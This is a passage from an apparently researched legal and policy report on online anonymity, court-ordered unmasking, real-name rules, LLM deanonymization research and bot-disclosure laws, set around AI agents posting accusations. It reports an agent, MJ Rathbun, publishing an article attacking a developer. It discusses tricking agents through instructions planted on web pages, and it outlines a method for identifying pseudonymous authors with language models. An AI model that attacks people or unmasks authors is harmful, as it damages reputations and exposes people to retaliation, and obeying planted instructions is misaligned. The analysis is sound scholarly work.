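Even so, such schemes saw little use. In *Can we help Tor users make legitimate edits?*, a discussion among Wikipedia's developers, Lewman and Weinberg exchanged messages describing Nymble as probably unready for production and perhaps already superseded by a newer design, BLACR. The Tor Project's *A call to arms* admits that putting these ideas into practice "has not gone well overall". Each website dealt with Tor on its own, and its operators rarely heard about solutions that had worked elsewhere. The sites also had different problems, since Wikipedia wanted to stop vandals while the review site Yelp wanted to stop competitors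 from copying its pages. Sites that depend on targeted advertising may not want anonymous visitors at all.

Another, simpler explanation is that sites had little reason to adopt Nymble. A site's operators can block Tor in minutes for free, and they never see the contributions they lose. To use Nymble, they would have had to install new software and rely on two outside organisations to serve a small group of users with a bad reputation. Cloudflare had a stronger reason to act because it handled Tor visitors for many sites. By 2017 it was developing anonymous tokens to limit how often those visitors could make requests.

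### Agents that connect through Tor

If Harbour Watch's operator sends the agent's posts through Tor, the electrician can use the forum's records to find only a volunteer who runs a Tor relay and knows nothing about the posts. Nobody can tell which hosting company rented out the server, so the electrician can't trace the operator through that company.

Tor hides an agent's address, but the agent still needs an account on the forum and, unless it runs on the operator's own hardware, another with a model vendor. The vendor's log would contain the accusation even if the agent connected to the vendor through Tor. An operator can also see from its own side that an agent is connecting to Tor, as the AI Security Institute's runaway test showed. Tor therefore makes an agent much harder for its victims to trace, but it doesn't necessarily hide the agent from the companies it depends on.

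An agent may also be worse than a careful person at staying hidden. It can run for months, and each new guard it uses might be hostile. With the 10% adversary above, the chance that at least one of four guards is hostile is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Agents also follow links and sometimes obey instructions they find on web pages, so an investigator might be able to trick one into connecting outside Tor and revealing its server's address, without exploiting a browser flaw. An operator can prevent this by forcing all of the machine's traffic through Tor. Police who tricked an agent this way would presumably face some of the same warrant questions as in Playpen, and an electrician who did so might break the law.

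In its original form, Nymble would work badly against agents. It gives each IP address one pseudonym a day because it assumes that addresses are hard to get in large numbers. Someone who rents 50 addresses gets 50 pseudonyms a day, and an agent can switch to another as soon as a site blocks the one it is using. Tsang and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and suggested tying pseudonyms to something else, such as payments, computing work or trusted hardware. Payments and computing work would make pseudonyms more expensive for an agent's operator, but also for a person with little money who needs to stay unnamed.

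A site could still limit volume, as nym.alias.net did, by capping the posts or login attempts it accepts from Tor as a whole. Singh and colleagues recommended such a limit because nearly 90% of the complaints unrelated to copyright were about high-volume abuse. A cap would not have stopped Harbour Watch, which did its damage with one post.

Blocking Tor completely would have stopped that post only until the operator switched to an ordinary rented server. The former apprentice, posting a true story by hand from a phone, would have lost one of the few free ways to keep their IP address out of the forum's records.

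## Pseudonymous platforms, court-ordered unmasking and real-name rules

Most people who post under a pseudonym do not use Tor, so the website and their internet provider usually hold records that could identify them. In the United States, someone harmed by a post can ask a court to order these companies to reveal the author, which lawyers call unmasking. South Korea tried checking people's names before they could post.

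### The route from a post to a name

In September 2004, someone using the name "Proud Citizen" posted two attacks on Patrick Cahill, a town councillor in Smyrna, Delaware, on a local newspaper's blog. One mentioned his "obvious mental deterioration" and the other called him paranoid. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) describes how Cahill and his wife tried to find the author:

1. They sued "John Doe" for defamation and invasion of privacy.
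2. With the court's permission, they questioned the blog's owner and obtained the IP address behind the posts.
3. The address belonged to Comcast, an internet provider. The Cahills got a court order requiring Comcast to name the subscriber.
4. Federal law required Comcast, as a cable company, to warn the subscriber first. Doe then asked the court to block the disclosure, without having to give a name.

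The Cahills had little to gain from suing the newspaper over the posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of something that another person supplied. In the leading case, decided in 1997, an anonymous America Online user had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and given the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and complained to America Online, but a federal appeals court held that the company was not liable even if it had been slow to remove the posts.

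Section 230 has exceptions, such as federal crimes and copyright, but none for defamation, so a defamed person can usually get damages only from the author. An American victim needs the author's name more than an English one does, because in England a website can lose its defence if it mishandles a complaint about an author whom the victim cannot identify.

### The *Dendrite* and *Cahill* tests

American courts are wary of unmasking anonymous speakers because of the Supreme Court's 1995 decision in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court held that the First Amendment protects an author's choice to stay anonymous, and called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

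The First Amendment does not protect defamation, but a court usually has to decide whether to unmask an author before anyone has proved that the post was defamatory. If the court orders disclosure and the claim then fails, it cannot make the author anonymous again.

An appeals panel of the New Jersey Superior Court (2001) dealt with this problem in *Dendrite v. Doe*. Dendrite, a company that sold software and services to drug makers, wanted Yahoo to identify "xxplrr", who had posted nine comments on a message board about its shares. The comments accused its president of changing the accounts to boost earnings and of trying in vain to sell the company. The panel told trial judges to take four steps before ordering disclosure:

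1. Have the plaintiff try to notify the author, including by a message on the same board, and allow time for a reply.
2. Have the plaintiff set out the exact statements at issue.
3. Check that the plaintiff has produced enough evidence to support each element of the claim.
4. Weigh the author's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite failed at the third step because it had not shown that the posts had harmed it, so xxplrr stayed anonymous.

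In Cahill's case, the trial judge had used a much weaker test that required only a good-faith basis for the claim, information directly related to it, and no other way to get the name. The Delaware Supreme Court thought even silly claims could pass this test. It worried that some plaintiffs sue only to identify their critics, then drop the case and take revenge in other ways. The court kept *Dendrite*'s requirements for notice and evidence, and equated the evidence requirement with the standard for summary judgment, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. It dropped the separate balancing step because it thought the evidence test already strikes the balance.

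A public figure such as Cahill must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Shambaugh might have had to prove the same. Because this is very hard to prove about an unknown person, the court required evidence only on the elements within the plaintiff's control.

Cahill lost anyway, because the court thought any reasonable reader would take the posts as opinion. It relied partly on a general view that people do not go to blogs and chat rooms for facts. That reasoning is weaker now that many people choose a tradesman by reading strangers' online reviews.

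Other states have adopted versions of these tests. Maryland's highest court largely followed *Dendrite* in 2009, according to internetcases' *Anonymous sender of beer pong email gets to remain unknown*. Bick (2013) writes in *Identifying Unnamed Online Speakers* that before *Dendrite*, plaintiffs filed thousands of suits a year to identify online speakers, and courts enforced the subpoenas almost automatically. He credits *Dendrite* with reducing both the number of suits and the near-automatic enforcement. This is plausible, but the number of suits could also have fallen for other reasons.

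The protection also depends on how the author acted. In the New Jersey Superior Court's *Warren Hospital v. John Does*, someone broke into a hospital's internal network and sent defamatory messages to its staff. The appeals panel held that the trial judge should not have applied *Dendrite* strictly to protect the alleged hackers.

### One post under both tests

Suppose Harbour Watch wrote on the town forum, "This electrician took $2,000 deposits from three families on Mill Road and never did the work." The electrician sues John Doe and asks the court to order the forum to hand over its records.

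Under the good-faith test, the electrician would almost certainly succeed. Both stricter tests would require the electrician to post a notice in the forum thread and give Harbour Watch time to respond. The electrician would then need evidence, such as a screenshot of the post, a sworn statement that it is false, records of the jobs on Mill Road, and a message from a customer who cancelled after reading it. The cancellation would help most in New Jersey, given what happened to Dendrite. In Delaware, a libel plaintiff need not prove financial loss.

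A private person such as the electrician generally has to show negligence instead of actual malice. The court in *Cahill* did not address this, but its reasoning would probably also excuse the electrician from proving how careful an unknown author had been. The claim about the deposits is specific and easy to check, so the electrician would probably get the records under either test. If the post had only called the electrician "the biggest crook in town", a judge would probably treat it as opinion and refuse to order the records released.

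The tests are less reliable when the accusation is true. Under *Cahill*, a plaintiff can use their own sworn statement as evidence that an accusation is false, so an electrician who really took the deposits could meet that requirement by lying under oath. The former apprentice could oppose the request anonymously through a lawyer, but the best proof might be a receipt that only one or two employees had seen, and filing it could reveal who the apprentice is. *Dendrite*'s fourth step at least lets a judge consider what would happen to the apprentice after disclosure. It also makes the result harder to predict, but that seems acceptable when a mistake could destroy someone's livelihood.

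### When an agent wrote the post

If Harbour Watch is an agent, the forum would normally keep its protection under Section 230, because someone else still supplied the text. The vendor whose model drafted the accusation has a less certain claim to that protection, because Section 230 does not cover a company for information it helped to create.

Notice would work less well because a message in the thread might reach only the agent, which might ignore it or reply itself. MJ Rathbun's operator usually told the agent to handle comments itself. Such an operator could lose the chance to object without knowing anyone had asked for their name. The cable-company rule that helped Doe would not cover an ordinary hosting company, so the court should require the forum and the host to forward the notice to the account holder.

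Courts would do better to apply the same unmasking test whether a person or an agent seems to have drafted the post. The electrician might also argue that an agent has no right to speak anonymously, so the court should apply a weaker test. This argument has some support. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But the court order would expose the operator, who does have First Amendment rights and may have dictated every word. Judges often could not tell whether the operator or the agent had chosen the words until they had unmasked someone. If posts by agents got less protection, plaintiffs would also have a reason to allege that any well-written criticism came from an agent.

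Comcast could match Proud Citizen's IP address to a household, but Harbour Watch's might lead only to a rented server, and the plaintiff would then need another subpoena to identify the operator. *Cahill* also leaves the question of fault until after the speaker is identified, and fault is harder to settle when the operator may never have read the post.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea's parliament amended the law on communications networks in January 2007, after several cases around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed or viciously attacked individuals. The amendment required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post on public message boards. A website that defied an order to comply could be fined up to 30 million won.

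Users could still post under invented names. In Froomkin's terms, the law required traceable pseudonymity. Most sites sent a user's name and state-assigned resident registration number to a credit-rating agency for checking. The site had to keep the identity information until six months after the post came down, so it might have to keep the information forever if nobody removed the post.

The rule at first covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, did not apply the rule to blogs or social networks. YouTube turned off uploads and comments on its Korean site in 2009 to avoid checking names.

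The commission's figures show a small benefit, with abusive comments falling from 13.9% of comments in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008. This is a poor test because the rule took effect halfway through 2007 and there was no comparison group. Even so, a large improvement in people's behaviour seems unlikely given these figures.

The rule also required large websites to keep identity records that they might otherwise have deleted. In July 2011, attackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. The rule was not solely to blame, because Korean companies had collected registration numbers for other purposes long before it was introduced.

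On 23 August 2012, the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule. It accepted that preventing abuse and helping victims were legitimate aims, but held that the state could pursue them with less intrusive measures. Police could trace wrongdoers afterwards by IP address, sites could remove or temporarily block posts, and victims could sue. Abusers could also evade the rule by using another person's name and number.

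The court found that the rule did too much harm for a doubtful benefit. The commission's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts. Users were moving to foreign sites and to social networks that the rule did not cover, while foreigners without a registration number could not post. Storing data for long periods increased the risk of leaks and misuse. People unsure of what the law prohibited might keep quiet, and the court objected to treating all citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

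The court's claim that police could use IP addresses instead is weaker for agents, which can run on servers rented under false details. But an operator who can rent a server that way might also buy a stolen registration number. The court later upheld identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, by five votes to four, according to Asia Business Daily.

### Whether names improve conduct

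South Korea's figures do not show whether the people who posted would have behaved better if their names had been public. Rost, Stahel and Frey studied this question in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (2016), using comments on openPetition, a German petition site. They counted insults, swearwords and expressions of disgust in 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions from 2010 to 2013. About a fifth of the comments contained at least one.

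Everyone who signed a petition had to give the site a name and address, but could choose to show the public only a postcode. People who hid their names were slightly less aggressive than those who showed them, scoring 0.02 lower on the study's logarithmic scale, or roughly 2%. The difference is statistically significant largely because the sample was so big. It was wider on controversial petitions and those connected to a scandal.

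Rost and colleagues explain this by arguing that people who attack a politician or company often think they are defending a social norm. They are proud of what they are doing, and a real name makes their criticism more credible. This explanation fits the petition site well, but commenters chose whether to display their names, so the angriest supporters of a cause may simply have been the most willing to sign openly. The study is good evidence that real names do not stop public outrage. It does not show how people behave when nobody can identify them, because the site could trace even those who hid their names. Only 4% of the petitions targeted an individual, so the study also provides little evidence about attacks on someone like the electrician.

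Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, compared three sets of rules on the Huffington Post news site, using about 45 million comments from January 2013 to early 2015. Until December 2013, users could choose any name and easily create more accounts. The site then required new users to verify their accounts through Facebook but let them use an invented public name. From June 2014, comments appeared under users' Facebook names.

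The team measured "cognitive complexity", a score based on word counts. Long words and words such as "because" and "perhaps" raise it, while negations and words such as "absolutely" lower it. In earlier research, the score correlated with how well people justified their opinions, but it does not measure politeness.

Comments scored highest in the middle period, when people had lasting pseudonyms. The departure of the worst users does not fully explain this, because the score also rose by 0.24 points among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change. That rise is somewhat smaller than the 0.32-point gap another study found between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. When the site switched to Facebook names, the score fell again. Moore and colleagues suggest that people with a lasting name on the site felt answerable to its other readers, while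 people posting through Facebook may have been writing partly for their friends.

The evidence for the fall is weaker because only 8,805 people could be followed through the second change, and all of them had already used their Facebook picture on the site. The site may also have changed its moderation at the same time. The first result is more convincing, and suggests that a forum can improve its arguments by making pseudonyms harder to replace, without showing anyone's real name.

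### Agents that can replace a pseudonym at no cost

The Huffington Post result depended on the difficulty of starting again. Moore and colleagues quote a 2001 paper by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, which observed that cheap pseudonyms create "opportunities to misbehave without paying reputational consequences". Suppose a harmful post is worth G to an operator. Abandoning the account afterwards means losing a reputation worth R and paying c for a new account. Fear of losing the name deters the operator only if

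R + c > G

R may be large for someone who has spent years earning respect on a forum, but both R and c may be close to zero for an agent with a new account, like MJ Rathbun's on GitHub.

A forum can raise R by restricting newcomers, for example by checking all their posts for the first month. Friedman and Resnick treat distrust of newcomers as a burden that honest people bear because others can discard their names. Agents make this worse because an operator could open 50 accounts and have agents post harmless, useful comments from all of them until the month is over. This would take the operator almost no effort, while a person who needed to post one urgent warning would have to wait.

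The Huffington Post's verification worked partly because a convincing Facebook account takes some effort to build. Agents could be held to the same result if something similar limited how many names each operator could use. Examples include a charge for each account or proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human without revealing their identity.

Even then, an agent would not necessarily care about its reputation. A person may write more carefully because other readers will remember, but an agent does so only if its model or instructions lead it to, or if its operator watches what happens to the account. The study's measure would not help show whether an agent cares, because a language model can easily put long words and "because" in a malicious post. A lasting name is also less informative when agents share accounts, as the AI Security Institute's agents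 did.

Lasting names would still help other people on the forum, who could look up what an account had done before and block it. This is largely why the administrators of nym.alias.net left badly behaved nyms open.

### Unmasking by language models

A subpoena is unnecessary if someone can work out an author's name from their posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) showed that language models can cheaply identify many people this way.

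The study started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised what each person had revealed about their work, interests and life, leaving out names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for each person. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of its guesses were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

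For larger searches, the team built a four-step system. First, a model summarizes the identifying details in the posts. The system then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar profiles. Another model reasons about which of these is the best match. Finally, the system estimates its confidence in the match, so that it can give no answer when confidence is low.

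The system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When the team set it so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. Similarity search without the reasoning step found 4.4%, and an adaptation of an older method that researchers had used to identify people in Netflix's film ratings found 0.1%.

People who reveal less are harder to find. In another test, the team split each Reddit user's film comments into two profiles and tried to match the profiles using only which films the user discussed and how much they liked them. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common.

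These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide, and two halves of one person's Reddit history are naturally similar. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high, but argue that the low rate of false matches should hold in real attacks.

That depends heavily on how often the right person is among the candidates at all. The team's formula for precision makes this clear:

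precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of pseudonyms whose owner is among the candidates. For those pseudonyms, T is how often the system names the right person and W is how often it names the wrong one. F is how often it names somebody when the owner is not among the candidates. Suppose T is 50% and W and F are each 1%. If every owner is among the candidates, precision, the share of names that are right, is 98%. If only 1% of owners are, precision falls to 33%, and about two in three people the system names are innocent.

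An attacker can reduce such mistakes by accepting only the most confident matches. From the Reddit data, Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one pseudonym in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. But they measured the false-match rate on only about 5,000 pseudonyms without a match, so this estimate requires the system to have made no false matches among them. If the true rate were just one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. Their results for large pools in which most people have a match are much better supported.

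Such a search has none of the safeguards in *Dendrite*, whether its result is right or wrong. The author receives no notice and cannot object, and nobody has to show that the post did any harm. A company that wanted to find an employee behind a critical account could skip the lawsuit and run the search for a few dollars. Governments could do the same to dissidents, and an abusive partner could look for someone who had fled. Someone the system wrongly named might lose a job without learning why.

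Platforms could make bulk copying of posts harder, and vendors could train models to refuse requests to identify people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would help much, because the attack consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless on its own. Changing one's writing style is not enough, because the system relies mainly on what people reveal about their lives. The safest course is to use a new name for each sensitive subject, but that means giving up the lasting pseudonym that seemed to improve discussion at the Huffington Post.

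The method should work much less well for identifying an agent's operator. A person who posts for years mentions jobs, places, hobbies and complaints that also appear elsewhere. An agent may write thousands of posts without revealing anything about its operator, unless the operator put personal details in its instructions or gave it access to private files. If the former apprentice had used the same forum name to ask about a trade exam and a local football team, a model might find the apprentice for a few dollars. If the rival electrician had left all the writing to an agent, the model would have far fewer clues.

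## Laws that require bots to disclose themselves

A bot-disclosure law requires an automated system to tell people that it is not human. These laws differ in who must disclose, what triggers the requirement and who can punish violations, but nearly all let the operator remain unnamed.

### California's 2019 law and the attempt to widen it

California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, was a response to automated accounts that posed as people to sell things or sway elections. It applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person. A prosecutor has to show that the user intended to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, and did so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or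 influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

These conditions exclude many cases. If the rival electrician runs Harbour Watch and wants his victim's customers, a prosecutor could at least argue that he was trying to encourage a sale. If the operator is the resident with the muddled digest, the law does not apply, even though the post does the same damage.

Assemblymember Lori Wilson's bill, AB 410, would have dropped the conditions about intent, sales and votes. Its early wording placed the duties on the bot itself, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 410* (2025). The committee's amendments moved them to the person who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. That person would have had to make sure the bot disclosed what it was on first contact, answered truthfully if anyone asked, and did not try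 to mislead people about its identity. The state attorney general and local prosecutors could have sought civil penalties.

The amendments also limited the bill to bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, and exempted bots with some form of human oversight. The oversight exemption would probably have covered the Zurich experiment on Reddit, because a researcher checked each comment before it was posted.

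The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. A Senate committee held the bill on 29 August, which stopped it before a vote by the full Senate. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) lists this as the last action.

### Consumer laws in Maine, Utah and California

Other states have limited their laws to businesses and their customers. A 2025 Maine law prohibits using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets clear notice. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice, which the state's attorney general can pursue. Violations are much easier to prove than under California's law, because the attorney general has to show how an ordinary customer would understand the exchange but doesn't have to prove what the business intended.

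Utah requires less disclosure. Since May 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction has had to disclose it only when the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it at the start of certain high-risk exchanges. The state's consumer protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A duty to answer is easy to comply with, but it protects only people who already suspect they are dealing with AI. In the Zurich experiment, the team reported that nobody on Reddit voiced that suspicion.

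California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, prohibits a large private business from representing that a customer service chatbot is human (California Legislature, *AB 1609*, 2026). The business must also disclose clearly that the chatbot is artificial, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609*. This duty takes effect in 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). The committee's definition of "services" leaves out any service with a free version, which would exclude many online companies. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that large businesses must also make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or else schedule an appointment. Certain large businesses must also list contact information on their websites.

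A customer who deals with a known company can already find someone to complain to, so these laws address deception more than hidden operators. California's law on companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships, took effect in January 2026 and at least lets users act for themselves. According to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees.

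### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The broadest disclosure law in force is Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design those systems so that people are informed that they are interacting with AI. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name or trademark. The duty applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not they charge for the system.

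The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty. They list coding agents and bots on social networks among the systems covered. They exclude spam filters and exchanges between machines that no person will see. They also exclude messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent, because the person is then the one communicating.

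People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system no later than their first interaction with it, and again whenever they ask or seem confused. An AI label at the top of an agent's email is enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, or a vague word such as "assistant" is not. The provider may leave out the notice if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left".

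A company that sells a general-purpose agent may not know whom the agent will contact. Under the guidelines, the company should then design and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

Deployers, who use AI systems under their own authority, have a separate duty under Article 50(4) to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines recommend that the responsible person, company or office publish its identity and contact details, so an author who wants to remain unnamed may find it easier to add the label.

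The Act does not impose deployers' duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission interprets this exclusion broadly enough to cover a person who makes deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and spreads them on social media, unless the person earns regular income from it. The provider must still build the disclosure into the system.

Free and open-source systems must also comply with Article 50, although the Act exempts them from many other rules. But someone who publishes only a component that is not itself an AI system, such as a model or a software tool, has no duty under the article.

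Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems, including those whose provider also makes the underlying model. Anyone who thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to an authority.

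Those authorities had a slow start. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao Ya (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Naming the person behind an agent

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines is far more demanding. It requires providers to design agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission's reasoning is that people need to know where an agent's authority comes from and who is accountable for what it does. If every agent complied, the electrician would learn from the post itself who was behind Harbour Watch.

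The requirement in paragraph 31 of the guidelines has weak legal support. Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines' own description of what the notice must contain also mentions only the system's artificial nature. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider could argue that paragraph 31 adds a duty the legislators never enacted.

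It has also been somewhat unclear whether the guidelines apply yet. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved only their content. They were to apply only once formally adopted, which would happen when all the translations were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. National authorities will probably follow them either way, since they have little other guidance.

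Paragraph 31 makes sense for an agent that books a table or negotiates a contract, because the other side needs to know who it is dealing with. California has long had a similar rule for automated phone calls, which must begin with a human voice giving the name, address and phone number of any business or organisation behind the call. On a forum, the same requirement would end pseudonymity for anyone who uses an agent.

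The personal-use exclusion would not protect the former apprentice, because it removes only a deployer's duties and paragraph 31 concerns how the provider designs the agent. If the apprentice asked a commercial agent to post a true warning about the electrician, an agent built to the Commission's specification would attach the apprentice's name. The guidelines do not address whether the agent could instead give a pseudonym or a way to contact the apprentice through the provider. Either would protect the apprentice much better, and contact through the provider would still let the electrician send a complaint.

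The disclosure would also be only as reliable as the provider's information. An agent that has only a user's nickname and throwaway email address cannot disclose the user's legal name, and a dishonest operator could give the agent someone else's name.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require bots to identify themselves to websites. It defines a bot as software that accesses a website or other internet source, and expressly includes AI agents. A "stealth bot" is one that does so without first disclosing its identity and purpose, for example by sending a false user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a program to a website.

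The bill would prohibit using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation. It would also prohibit intentionally passing a bot off as a person when the bot's use is connected with generative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could sue on behalf of their residents.

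The sponsors' main concern is software that copies web pages for AI companies. The Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) complains that many of these crawlers ignore industry standards or pose as human visitors. The bill would therefore give website owners information that their users might never see. It would require bots to disclose their identity and purpose, but it does not specify that they must name their operators. A truthful user-agent string could contain only the name of a widely used program.

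Laurel Lee, a Republican from Florida, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it remains. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's *US SB5117* (2026) lists a Senate bill on chatbot transparency from the same day, which is also in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025) would require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to an AI system.

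### MJ Rathbun under each law

None of the newer rules applied to MJ Rathbun in February 2026, and several would not have applied where the people involved lived. The table leaves both problems aside and is based only on what the agent did.

| Law or bill | Would it have covered the agent? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2019 law | No | The agent was not trying to encourage a sale or influence a vote |
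| AB 410 (not passed) | Probably | It communicated autonomously and could pass for a human |
| Maine's law | No | Shambaugh was not a consumer in a transaction |
| Utah's law | No | There was no consumer transaction, and the agent answered truthfully when asked |
| AB 1609 (from 2027) | No | The agent was not a large business's customer service chatbot |
| Article 50(1) | Possibly | It depends on who counts as the provider |
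| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (not passed) | Probably not | The agent admitted to being AI, and one code change hardly burdens GitHub |

EU law leaves unclear who must build in the disclosure, because OpenClaw is free software with no model of its own. If OpenClaw counts as a complete AI system, its developers may have to do so. If it is only a component, they have no such duty, and the provider may be the operator, who connected it to a model and set it to work under the name MJ Rathbun. The personal-use exclusion would not help an operator who counts as a provider, because it covers only deployers. But the Commission's examples of people who build a system for their own use are companies and public bodies, and no court seems to have decided whether a hobbyist counts as a provider.

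The article attacking Shambaugh might also have needed a label under Article 50(4), since the use of AI in open-source software is arguably a matter of public interest. But the operator called the project a social experiment and is not known to have earned anything from it, so it probably counts as personal use under the Commission's interpretation.

The agent could easily have complied with AB 410. It already said it was an AI when asked, and would only have had to add a sentence saying so to its first comment. If it had failed to disclose, its operator would have faced the penalty, but a prosecutor would first have had to find that person. The prosecutor would have had better tools than Shambaugh had, but would have started from the same Gmail address and GitHub account.

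Only paragraph 31 would have required the agent to reveal whom it was acting for. This operator had deliberately withheld personal details from the agent and, because the software was freely available, could presumably have removed any instruction to disclose them.

### Compelled speech

The main legal objection to these laws in the United States is that the government may not normally force people to say things. EFF wrote to the California committee that a disclosure rule for all bots, including harmless ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. It pointed out that some chatbots only deliver answers people wrote in advance, and that people also write the code for more sophisticated ones.

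The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, which usually restrict speech less than the alternatives. Under AB 410, a bot could discuss anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. The committee also argued that people have a strong interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human in almost any setting where they could mistake a bot for one.

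The committee also argued that the output of modern AI is only loosely connected to any person's speech. It relied on a 2024 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that technology may weaken the link between what an AI system does and a human's right to free speech. A programmer who writes a fixed reply knows what the program will send, whereas nobody knows in advance what a language model will write. But the committee conceded that someone may shape a model's output so closely that it conveys their own views. It cited the law professor Eugene Volokh and his colleagues, who expect difficult disputes about when this is the case.

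The first reply is stronger, because it doesn't require a judge to determine how much of a post came from the operator. An AI label alone also burdens a speaker less than the Ohio law that the Supreme Court struck down in *McIntyre*, which required people who wrote election leaflets to give their names. The former apprentice could label a post as AI-written and still keep the job. An American law modelled on paragraph 31 would be much harder to defend, at least for political posts, because it too would require speakers to give their names.

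### People mistaken for bots

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo pointed out that enforcing a law that applies only to bots can threaten human anonymity, even if the law doesn't require anyone to give a name. If the authorities wrongly suspect that an account is a bot, the person behind it may have to reveal their identity to prove they are human.

Such mistakes are likely. The California committee cites a study of 1,000 people in which most could not tell human social media posts from a bot's. The electrician could exploit this by reporting Harbour Watch as an undisclosed bot. Even if the apprentice had written every word by hand, the forum might demand a video call or an identity document before restoring the account.

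One answer is to require a prosecutor who suspects an account to first show a judge evidence of automation, such as MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity at regular intervals. A court could also require notice to the account holder, as in *Dendrite*. This would protect people from the state, but a cautious website could still suspend their accounts without going to court.

Legislators can also avoid giving websites a reason to investigate. California's 2019 law expressly imposes no duty on online platforms, although an early draft would have required them to investigate reports of suspected bots. AB 410 would have deleted the sentence that protects platforms. The committee said platforms should be covered when they use bots themselves, but a cautious platform might have taken the change as a reason to check its users. If the forum accepted proof of personhood, the apprentice could use it to answer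 the accusation without giving a name.

### Operators who ignore the law

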